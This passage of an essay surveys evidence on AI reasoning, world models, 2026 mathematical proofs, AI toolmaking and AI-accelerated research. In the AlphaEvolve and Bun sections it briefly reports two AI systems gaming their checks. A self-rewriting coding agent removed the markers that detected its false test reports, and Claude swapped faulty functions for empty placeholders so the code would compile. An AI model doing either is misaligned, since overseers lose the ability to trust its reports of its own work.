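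One of their tests used shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. The method is the same for any shift, but people on internet forums often use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers and puzzle hints, and rarely use a shift of 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded one message with a shift of 13 as "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." Given the same sentence with a shift of 12, it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

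The second answer is good English but has little to do with the cipher. When McCoy and colleagues kept the shift at 13 and varied the hidden sentence, GPT-4 decoded 51% of likely sentences and 13% of unlikely ones, such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" GPT-4 showed the same bias on other tasks. It could multiply a number by 9/5 and add 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, but it failed when asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31.

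Bayes' rule explains why probability matters in a task with only one right answer:

P(answer | cipher) ∝ P(cipher | answer) × P(answer).

If a model had learned the cipher perfectly, every wrong answer would have a fit of zero, and its probability as a sentence would not matter. Suppose instead that what the model learned is slightly imprecise.

| Candidate answer | Fit to the cipher | Relative probability as a sentence | Product |
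|---|---|---|---|
| Correct but unusual | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Wrong but ordinary | 0.01 | 1,000 | 10 |

The wrong answer comes out 11 times as likely as the right one, even though the model has good evidence against it. The model doesn't have to do this calculation explicitly. Any system that predicts text well under uncertainty will tend to behave as if it did.

McCoy and colleagues claimed only that such tasks are harder for language models, not that they are impossible. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the tests on o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. o1 scored 99.9% at forming acronyms from the second letters of words, against 100% for the first letters. On ciphers, its scores ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely. It handled unlikely sentences much better than GPT-4 did, but had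 the same bias toward likely ones. It also wrote more reasoning before it reached an unlikely answer, which suggests that the task was harder for it even when it succeeded.

A model that can run software can avoid the problem by writing a few lines of code to shift the letters, and McCoy and colleagues suggested something similar. The bias may still matter where no such program exists. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) describes a test for this bias in which the message contains no useful evidence about the shift, so the model's guess reveals which shifts it is biased toward.

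### A board inside the model

While ciphers reveal shortcuts through a model's outputs, Kenneth Li and colleagues examined a model's internals. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), they trained a small language model to predict the next move in lists of moves from the board game Othello. The model received only the names of squares, such as "D3", with no description of the board or of the rule that a move can flip a whole line of the opponent's pieces. It still learned to name legal moves almost every time.

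The model was unlikely to have memorized the games, because Othello has far too many possible ones. In one version, the researchers also removed from the training data every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves, and the model still predicted legal moves in games that began that way. To find out whether the model used a shortcut, they trained a separate program, called a probe, to read the state of each square from the model's internal activity, and it succeeded. They then changed the activity to match a board with one piece flipped, and the model predicted moves that were legal on the altered board.

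*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares this to a crow that has listened to people playing Othello and calls out legal moves from outside the window. Someone looks outside and finds two kinds of seeds laid out in a grid that matches the current position. The obvious conclusion is that the crow uses the seeds to keep track of the game, and the case becomes very strong if moving a seed changes the crow's next call. Li and colleagues in effect moved a seed and found that the call changed.

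Later work simplified the finding and extended it to more models. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that the model labels each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty", from the point of view of the player about to move. The original team had looked for black and white, which made the model's representation of the board seem more complicated than it was. With the new labels, researchers could change a piece in that representation by simple addition and subtraction on the model's internal numbers. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard tested seven language models and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy.

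A model of the board can be untidy, however. *OthelloGPT Learned a Bag of Heuristics* (2024) found that the same kind of network works out the board from many small rules that each apply in particular circumstances. Enough of these shortcuts can add up to a working model of a small world, so the boundary between shortcuts and models is less sharp than in the table of senses.

### Orbits without Newton

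A network can also predict extremely well without having the model a scientist would want. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a network on 10 million sequences of planetary positions from simulated solar systems. It became very good at predicting where the planets would go next. They wanted to know whether it had moved beyond describing the shapes of orbits, as Kepler did, to explaining them with a force that also governs falling apples, as Newton did.

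They gave the trained network a small amount of data on a new task that depends on the same physics, and looked at how it filled in the rest. A network that had learned Newton's laws should extend the data consistently with them, but this one mostly did not. The researchers also trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, then searched for a formula that matched its predictions. The resulting law was nonsensical, and it differed depending on which sample of solar systems they used.

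It is less surprising than it sounds that a network can predict orbits without knowing about forces. Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be a planet's last three daily positions. A simple rule for the next one is

x₄ ≈ 3x₃ − 3x₂ + x₁.

This rule does not use mass or gravity. For a planet on a circular orbit like the Earth's, which covers about 2.6 million km a day, it is off by only about 760 km. A network with billions of positions to learn from can find much better rules of this kind, but those rules do not help it calculate a force.

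The two studies' results differ partly because their tasks require different things. It is almost impossible to name legal Othello moves reliably without tracking the pieces, while good orbital predictions do not require Newton's law. Training produces a model of the world to the extent that prediction requires one. Vafa and colleagues saw some sign of this in Othello too, where a network they trained to reconstruct boards sometimes got pieces wrong but produced a board with exactly the same legal moves.

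This limits what a system can learn from prediction alone. The limit applies less directly to a system that can choose its own experiments, since a scientist deciding between two possible laws can look for a case where their predictions differ.

### How a model adds

In March 2025 Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which traced the steps inside a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers built a more readable stand-in for the network from features like the one for surprise in Kim and colleagues' experiment, then followed how one feature influenced the next. One of their examples was how the model adds 36 and 59.

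The model used two routes at once:

1. One route estimated the size of the answer. It combined "about 36" and "about 60" to get something near 92.
2. The other route found the last digit exactly. It combined a number ending in 6 with a number ending in 9 to get a number ending in 5.
3. The model put the results together. Only one number from 88 to 97 ends in 5, so the answer was 95.

The estimate only has to fall in the right range of ten. If it fell outside that range, the last digit of the answer would still be correct, but the answer would be off by a multiple of 10, for example 85 or 105.

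The model did not recall the whole sum or merely guess a likely number. The last-digit route does use a stored fact, that 6 and 9 make 15, but so does a child who has learned to add. The same features also appeared in other settings. In one list of scientific references, the model used them to work out a journal's year from its volume number, though nobody had asked it to do a sum.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, writing down 5 and carrying the 1. It had learned to explain addition from human explanations, but it had learned to add by getting sums right, and nothing in its training forced its explanations to match its method. A model's description of a familiar method is therefore poor evidence that it used that method. People also give mistaken accounts of their own thinking.

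Written reasoning calls for similar caution. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) examined cases where small language models changed their approach partway through a mathematics problem, which can look like a person having second thoughts. If doubt caused these shifts, they should be more common when the model is uncertain, but they were not in the Qwen and Llama models the researchers checked.

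### The Illusion of Thinking and its critics

A few months after the addition study, Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple argued that reasoning models do much less than they appear to. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), they tested models on puzzles that they could make harder one step at a time, such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. On easy puzzles, ordinary language models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty, but both kinds scored zero on the hardest.

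The team also found that models wrote less reasoning as they approached the point of collapse, although they had room for more. Giving them the method for the Tower of Hanoi hardly helped. This seems to be evidence against the idea that the models apply procedures, because a person who has the method can keep following it.

But solving the puzzle with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and the models had to write out all of them. Suppose a model has learned the method and gets each move right 99.9% of the time, independently of the other moves.

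| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect answer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |

Its scores would collapse, although it knows the method just as well at 12 disks as at 5.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) raised objections of this kind and concluded that the tests could not distinguish reasoning from typing. Alex Lawsen wrote it with the model Claude Opus, which did most of the writing. He pointed out that some of Apple's river-crossing puzzles had no solution, so the models got zero for not solving them. He also found that models could write a short program to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. Lawsen later said the comment had begun as a joke and contained errors, but he was right about the impossible puzzles.

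In July 2025, Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues reran some of the tests more carefully. Once they left out the impossible cases, a model could solve river crossings with more than 100 pairs of travellers. On the Tower of Hanoi, models still struggled at around eight disks, even when they could work in stages. So length and weak execution were both part of the problem.

These objections apply less to one of Apple's results. A model that solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, failed on a river crossing that takes 11. The Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming courses, while river crossings of that size are much less common. McCoy and colleagues found the same sensitivity to familiar tasks with ciphers. But Apple's result is evidence about the models of 2025, and later models have done things that are much harder to explain by familiarity.

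### The proofs of late 2026

Open problems in mathematics are a good test of whether an AI system is only recalling answers, because nobody has written the answers down. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic released a solution to the invariant subspace problem by an internal version of its model Claude. Antipov (2026) reports in *5 страниц против столетия исследований* that the solution fills five pages.

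The problem concerns rules, called operators, that transform every point in a space. A rotation about a vertical axis, for instance, moves most points but keeps the axis in place and the horizontal plane through the centre within itself. A Hilbert space has lengths and angles like ordinary space but can have infinitely many dimensions. Mathematicians wanted to know whether every well-behaved operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space must keep some smaller closed space within itself, and Claude constructed one that does not.

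Anthropic also released a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. In *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), Go Check Yourself describes an independent rebuild that passed three checking programs. The auditors also made sure that the formal statement was about Hilbert spaces, because mathematicians already had counterexamples for the broader class of Banach spaces.

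On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, hours apart. The problem can be illustrated with a table of numbers with rows (a, b) and (c, d). Its determinant is ad − bc, and its permanent is ad + bc. For a table with 20 rows and columns, both are sums of 20! ≈ 2.4 × 10¹⁸ products. The determinant can still be computed quickly, because the minus signs let most of the work cancel. In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that no fast method exists for the permanent, as Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains.

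"Fast" here means that the number of additions and multiplications grows no faster than some fixed power of n, the size of the table. According to Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Anthropic's proof shows that the permanent needs at least

exp(c (log n)^(4/3))

operations for some constant c. A fixed power of n can be written as nᵏ = exp(k log n). However large k is, (log n)^(4/3) eventually outgrows k log n, so no fixed power is enough. OpenAI's result has 5/4 in place of 4/3, which is slightly weaker but leads to the same conclusion.

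A shortcut that usually works would not be enough to prove this theorem. The theorem covers every possible way to compute the permanent, so no number of examples could establish it, and the checking program rejects any proof with an invalid step. The model may have discarded many failed attempts, so its ideas were not necessarily all sound. But the model and checker together can do more than produce text that resembles a proof.

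A critic could still say the models recombined techniques from their training data. Aaronson thought both proofs begin with a difficult kind of "compression" and end with diagonalization, which he called "the oldest trick in the book". Georg Cantor used diagonalization in the 19th century to build a number that differs from every number on a list in at least one digit. But human mathematicians reuse old tricks too, and the compression seems to be new. Tom Gur of Cambridge told New Scientist that the work goes far beyond the techniques mathematicians had before, as reported in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026). Varun Kanade of Oxford thought P versus NP, a more famous question, would still need new methods.

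Two companies' models found similar arguments. Minsky would have expected different minds to reach the same idea if few ideas work, but both models had also learned from the same mathematical literature, which may explain the similarity.

### Whether the proofs read as human

Mathematicians disagree more about what these proofs are worth to people than about whether they are correct. The shortest ones look much like ordinary papers. On the same day as the VP ≠ VNP proofs, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a fast new method for finding the minimum-weight network that connects a set of points. They wrote that its main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", in a passage that Aaronson quotes. They checked, simplified and clarified the argument themselves. So people could follow and restate the ideas, although the model's version needed editing first.

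The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how evenly the prime numbers are spread, is at the other extreme. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced the proof on 20 November with 17.4 million lines of Lean. Aaronson expected that mathematicians would be satisfied only when they could explain and reconstruct the ideas themselves, and that this would probably take years.

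De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof should be something people can share, understand and gain insight from. They point out that human proofs are often incomplete and contain small mistakes, which other mathematicians can repair because they grasp the idea. A Lean proof includes every detail, but its idea may be hard to find. Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, takes a similar view from the mathematician Bill Thurston, who thought that the product of mathematics was understanding and that theorems alone were not enough.

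These are good reasons to want better explanations, but they don't show that the models were only matching patterns, since someone can have a deep idea and explain it badly. In the 1980s, Letovsky studied how programmers come to understand unfamiliar code by having them think aloud as they worked on it. A Lean proof is a kind of program, so in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility* (2026) he hopes that what people have learned about making code comprehensible may help with proofs. On that view, proofs are hard to understand partly because of how they are presented, which might be fixable.

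### ARC-AGI-3

Models can learn mathematics from a vast literature, but Chollet's ARC Prize organisation designed its ARC-AGI-3 test so that they would have no comparable material to learn from. The test consists of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and then plan how to reach it. People can solve all the games.

| Date (2026) | Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted to the model |
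|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best available models | Under 1% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The September scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Faisal (2026) reports the perfect score in *ARC Prize 2026*, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the 70.3% figure from ARC Prize.

The gap between the columns comes mainly from differences in memory. In the standard setup, a model keeps only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also preserves its earlier reasoning and condenses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the effect on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level under the official setup, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with the two settings enabled. A person who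 forgot their reasoning after each move would also do badly, so the low scores in the spring were partly due to the models' limited memory.

GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. It turned each unfamiliar game into a set of logical rules and invented a shorthand to record the state of the game and plan ahead. Unlike the model of the Othello board, this model of a small world was built during the test and written down where people could read it. Chollet's measure of intelligence would also take into account Astra's enormous experience from training, which a new player of these games doesn't have. Even so, neither recall nor a fixed shortcut could produce such scores on games with unfamiliar rules.

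LeCun said at Davos in January that current systems cannot build a world model that predicts the consequences of actions (Kahn, 2026, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*). Astra's result is some evidence against this, because it builds such a model for simple games. But LeCun was mainly concerned with the physical world, and he pointed to the lack of domestic robots. It is much easier to write down rules for a game with clear turns and a few moving parts than for how objects behave in a kitchen.

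The psychologist Gary Marcus, a critic of language models, had argued for years that AI needs symbolic models of the world. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) was pleased to find that Astra makes such models and called the system impressive. He thought the key question was how robust this ability is. He expected Astra to do best where a computer can check the answer and to have trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world.

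### Which differences remain

AI systems store and repeat a great deal of text, but recall is no longer a believable explanation of what they do in general. Shortcuts are a more believable explanation of particular failures, such as KataGo's weakness with rings and o1's trouble with unlikely sentences. Newer systems may have similar weaknesses that nobody has found, but a system that relied only on shortcuts could not have proved VP ≠ VNP.

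The systems apply learned procedures and models, as people do. If Gur is right about how far the techniques in the 2026 proofs go beyond earlier ones, the claim that the systems can do nothing else looks weak. Mathematicians could reasonably disagree about how much of a method must be new for it to count as new, and they would have the same difficulty judging a human colleague's work.

These systems differ from people mostly in where and how they fail, and in how little their explanations reveal about their methods. A human Go champion does not lose to a strategy that beginners can defeat, and a person who can shift letters by 13 places can shift them by 12. The systems may also differ from people in choosing what to work on. Hassabis said at Davos that coming up with an important conjecture is "much harder" than proving one. The proofs of late 2026 answered questions that people had already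 asked, and the games of ARC-AGI-3 have a goal that their designers set for the player to find.

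## AI systems that make tools and improve AI: 2023 to 2026

Good's argument requires a machine that can design better machines, and a machine that can prove theorems may not be able to do that. The evidence on design begins with a much simpler ability, finding a substitute for a missing tool.

### Drawing a circle with a teapot

Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023), in *Imitation versus Innovation*, asked children aged three to seven, adults and several language models how to do a job without the usual tool. For example, they had to choose a ruler, a teapot or a stove to draw a circle without a compass. The ruler is the object people associate with a compass, but only the teapot has a round base to trace. In an easier "imitation" task, participants chose the object that goes best with the usual tool, so the ruler was correct.

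On the imitation task, people scored 84.9% and GPT-4 scored 83.3%. The harder task separated them:

| | Chose the object that would work |
|---|---|
| Adults | 95.7% |
| Children | 85.2% |
| GPT-4 | 75.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 58.9% |

Yiu and colleagues suggested that learning from text may not be enough for tool innovation. *Reasoning about Affordances* (2025) points out that GPT-4 scored 9.3 points below the children, but the children scored 10.5 points below the adults, and nobody concluded that children cannot innovate. It also describes a retest with new items, such as digging a hole with a table tennis racket, that could not have been in the models' training data. GPT-4o did about as well as people when told to reason step by step. Adding more wrong options made the task harder for both. Models have improved a great deal since GPT-4o, so this result is a minimum for current ones.

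Choosing a tool from a list is easier than inventing one, though. Most children who can't invent a hook will still pick one when someone offers it, and a model that picks the teapot may likewise be unable to propose it without a list.

Experiments with robots come closer to real tool-making. In *Creative Robot Tool Use with Large Language Models* (2023), Mengdi Xu and colleagues used GPT-4 to plan how a four-legged robot could cross a gap between two sofas. The robot pushed a surfboard over the gap and walked across. In *VLMgineer* (2025), George Gao and colleagues used models that process both images and text to design tools and the movements for using them. A simulator scored each design, and the models altered and combined the best ones. The resulting tools did better than ones the models had designed to people's specifications. However, a simulator includes only the kinds of bending and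 slipping that its programmers put in, so a design that works in simulation may fail with real objects.

### Voyager's library of skills

Software is easier to make than a physical tool because writing the program is most of the work. Voyager, which Guanzhi Wang and colleagues introduced in 2023, used GPT-4 to play the building game *Minecraft* by writing short programs. GPT-4 proposed a task suited to what the player already had, such as making a stone shovel, and wrote a program to do it. If the program failed, GPT-4 received the error messages and tried again. A second copy of GPT-4 judged whether the task was complete.

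Voyager then stored each successful program and a description of it in a library. For each new task, it looked up the five most relevant programs, which the new program could call. For example, a program for making a pickaxe could call an earlier one for collecting wood. Voyager found 3.3 times as many kinds of item as earlier agents, although GPT-4 never changed. Without the library, its progress levelled off. The library also helped a different agent, which resembles the last step of human tool-making, passing the tool on.

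GPT-4's training data probably included many *Minecraft* guides, so the model did not invent all of the methods. It sometimes proposed making a copper sword, which did not exist in the game.

### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, improves programs by repeated trial and selection:

1. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a test that gives any version a score.
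2. AlphaEvolve picks some earlier versions from its database and shows them, with their scores, to a language model.
3. The language model proposes changes to the code.
4. The test runs the new version and scores it.
5. Promising versions go into the database, and the cycle starts again from step 2.

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 tables of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. The schoolbook method takes 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 tables with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and using it twice, once on the blocks and once inside them, takes 7 × 7 = 49. The saving grows when AlphaEvolve's method is applied to blocks within blocks. For a table with 4⁶ = 4,096 rows, the number of multiplications falls to (48/49)⁶ ≈ 88% of Strassen's total.

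AlphaEvolve also improved the technology it runs on. It made one of the core routines for training Gemini, the language model it uses, 23% faster, and this cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The second figure is smaller because the routine is only a small part of training. If a fraction p of a job becomes s times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole job becomes

1 / (1 − p + p/s)

times as fast. A routine that took about 5% of the training time would produce the saving that Google reported. At 1% a round, it would take 69 rounds to halve the training time. This is a case of a machine improving the machinery that produces its successor, as Good expected, but the gains are far too small for an explosion.

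AlphaEvolve builds on earlier attempts and their scores, much as the students in the wheel experiment did. The main differences are that a computer can test thousands of versions, while each student had five attempts, and that the language model draws on a vast number of other programs. People still do the first step, noticing what is missing, and decide what counts as better.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues presented in 2025, is a coding agent that rewrites its own program, but not the language model inside it, and keeps versions that do well on tests. Its score on a set of real programming problems rose from 20% to 50%. But when the researchers asked it to stop reporting tests it had not run, one version removed the markers they used to detect the false reports, which gave it a perfect score without solving the problem.

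### Rewriting Bun

The largest well-documented case of AI toolmaking is a rewrite of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript software. Its developers wrote it in Zig, a programming language in which programmers must release memory themselves, and small mistakes in doing so caused many leaks and crashes. Rust, another language, prevents most such mistakes. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner used Claude to translate all 535,496 lines in 11 days. Sumner created Bun and works at Anthropic, which bought it in December 2025.

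He first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate each pattern in the old code, then tried the resulting guide on 3 of the 1,448 files. At the peak, about 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One copy wrote each piece of code, and two others looked for faults. The reviewers saw only the changes, without the writer's reasoning, and had instructions to assume the code was wrong. Another copy then made the corrections.

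None of the code worked at first. The Rust compiler, which checks a program before it runs, reported about 16,000 errors, and Sumner's system divided them among the copies. The code then had to pass Bun's own test suite, which makes over a million separate checks. In two days the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23, and by the end every test passed on all six types of computer that Bun supports.

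Sumner put the cost at around $165,000 and estimated that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. The rewrite introduced 19 known faults, since fixed, and removed 128 old ones. Willison (2026) checked his own copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and found signs that it already ran on the new version. Claude had therefore rebuilt part of the software that people use to run Claude. Claude Code started 10% faster on Linux, but the change did not make the model more capable.

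This is a remarkable amount of engineering for one person to supervise, but it was a translation, which is unusually easy to check. The old program showed what every part should do, and its tests had accumulated over years. Even so, the checks could mislead. When Sumner wanted all the parts to compile, Claude replaced some of the faulty functions with empty placeholders, which do compile, and he had to change the instructions to stop it.

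### How much AI research AI does

Making tools matters most to the intelligence explosion when the tool is a better AI system. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI R&D work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led, and people supervised that work.

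A model might overrate another model's contribution, though a constant bias would affect the measured level more than the trend. Deciding who "led" a piece of research also takes judgement, because a person who chooses the question and rejects four bad answers may have contributed more than is apparent from the log. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to let outside evaluators verify such figures.

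AI's share of the work also doesn't measure how much faster research goes. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and nobody else worked any faster, research would go 1/0.74 ≈ 1.35 times as fast. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, spent several months inside Anthropic trying to measure the actual gain. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 until then, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. If so, AI must also have helped with much of the work that people led.

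The evidence for this is hard to assess. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR had no decisive evidence of the cause, and companies have also been adding computing power. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. The evaluators saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, but readers cannot check this because Anthropic also removed their analysis of bottlenecks.

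Researchers also disagree about how much staff productivity speeds up progress. Anthropic said that doubling overall progress would take about ten times the productivity gain it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets this as staff working about 40 times as fast, but guesses that 5 times would be enough. This eightfold difference makes any forecast based on productivity figures very uncertain.

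OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, describes a similar division of labour. The company says it has an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities and judge which results to pursue. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, gives OpenAI's November figures. Agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of tasks checking on a model's training but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model.

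### METR's task lengths and Kelly's objection

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains METR's best-known measure for comparing AI systems with people. METR records how long skilled professionals take to do a set of tasks, mostly in software. AI agents try the same tasks, usually six times each. METR then fits a curve that gives an agent's chance of success for a task of any length, where length is the time a professional needs. The agent's time horizon is the length at which this chance is 50%. It measures how hard a task the agent can do, and agents usually finish much faster than people.

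The curve has the form

P = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^k),

where t is the human time for the task, H is the time horizon and k sets how steeply success declines. With a horizon of 40 hours, which is one working week, and k = 0.9 for illustration, the predictions are:

| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 3 hours | 91% |
| 8 hours | 81% |
| 40 hours | 50% |
| 160 hours | 22% |

METR (2026) estimated that the length of tasks AI models can complete doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported new METR results that included much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models now complete tasks that take people about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That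 is a tenfold increase each year, compared with 3.3-fold at the earlier rate.

Kevin Kelly wrote in 2017 that he had asked AI researchers for evidence of exponential growth in machine intelligence and found none. Kurzweil told him that AI advanced one level at a time and each level took exponentially more effort. Kelly concluded that the inputs were growing exponentially but the output was not.

METR's results are the best evidence against Kelly, because task length is an output and it has grown exponentially for years. A defender of Kelly could still count each doubling as one level, so that AI gains a level every 3.6 months while the spending required multiplies. Both readings fit the same data, so the dispute is partly about which unit is meaningful. Hours of human work are clearly meaningful to an employer, but nobody has shown that they measure intelligence.

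Equal proportional increases in time horizon may not be equally difficult either. Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The models of 2024 were improving within the easier range, so early progress was less impressive than the trend suggests, and progress since then has been more impressive.

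Measurements are least certain for the longest tasks. As of January 2026, METR had measured how long humans take on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Despite this uncertainty, she thought her forecasts from two months earlier had been much too conservative.

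A more serious problem is that METR's tasks are tidier than most work. They come with clear instructions and an automatic score, and do not require knowledge of a company's existing code. The table predicts about 91% success at three hours, while OpenAI's agents achieved 46% on research tasks of roughly that length. The models and tasks differ, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the gap is large. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons at 80% success and finds that extrapolations of METR's trend are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. He adds that the gap is growing, which would make the trend less reliable for predicting automated research.

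### More code than products

According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match.

The formula for partial speed-ups can account for this. If writing code is 36% of the work of a release, making it 2.8 times as fast makes the whole process

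1 / (0.64 + 0.36/2.8) ≈ 1.3

times as fast, an increase of 30%. Even instant coding would raise it only to 1/0.64 ≈ 1.56. The 36% is chosen to fit, and some of the extra code may simply be worth less. But there is evidence of such a bottleneck at Anthropic, where The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code has become the slow step.

Firms can remove some bottlenecks by automating more steps as models become reliable enough. Sumner, for example, had copies of Claude do most of the reviewing. Finding users for a product is harder to automate, but AI research depends less on outside users, because a better training method is useful to a laboratory even if nobody else downloads it. The gap between code and releases is therefore better evidence about the wider economy than about the pace of AI research.

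### Whether the loop needs an automatic check

Most of these successes depended on a computer being able to check whether an attempt had worked. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where checking is easy and developers can use the results of the checks as rewards in training. It had too little data to rule out a similar acceleration on one of its other tests.

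METR's new results include tasks that need more judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new tests of AI systems for METR's researchers, who considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But the best models' test designs had improved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year. According to The Next Web, Claude's choice of next step at difficult points in real research at Anthropic matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

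Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won't stop AI progress*, argues that people who expect AI's weakness at hard-to-check tasks to stop its progress are confusing being worse at those tasks with improving slowly at them. He thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on them, though he allows that it may be improving more slowly than average at research taste and creative writing. He also suggests that finding more efficient ways to learn may be a checkable task.

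That last point is probably right for much of AI research, but some checks take far more time and computation than others. Researchers can run a one-second test 86,400 times a day, but they can run a test that requires a month of training on thousands of chips only 12 times a year. They often try an idea on a small model first, which takes much less computation, but some ideas that help small models fail in large ones. It can take years to find out whether a research direction was the right choice. AI should therefore speed up routines and experiments before it speeds up the choice of what to study, which is roughly what OpenAI and Anthropic report.

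A model's own judgement can sometimes replace the automatic check in this loop. Voyager discovered 73% fewer items when Wang and colleagues removed the copy of GPT-4 that judged its success. Claude's reviewers also found serious faults in Bun that the compiler had accepted. But *Minecraft* shows plainly whether a player has a pickaxe, and the final decision on Bun depended on its tests. Nobody has yet shown such a loop running for long on judgement alone.

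Good's ultraintelligent machine does not yet exist, since people remain better at some parts of research, but an intelligence explosion could begin with a less capable one. AI systems already do a substantial part of the work of improving AI, and they probably speed it up. It is still unknown whether each improvement will speed up the next by enough to keep the process going. A single doubling of the pace would bring advances sooner without causing an explosion. *When AI Builds AI*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that an explosion may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance, and that the public evidence depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

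## Why people expect the Singularity they expect, and who says it has begun: 1993 to 2026

An intelligence explosion may be hard to recognise while it is happening, but several prominent people said in 2026 that the Singularity had arrived or was about to. Others looked at the same machines and disagreed. Much of the dispute is about what "Singularity" means, a confusion nearly as old as Vinge's prediction.

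### Three ideas with one name

Yudkowsky (2007) described three schools of thought about the Singularity, each with a core claim and a strong claim. He complained that people were mashing the three into "Singularity paste".

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates he named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so change speeds up | Progress follows smooth curves, so people can predict roughly when new technologies will arrive | Kurzweil and others |
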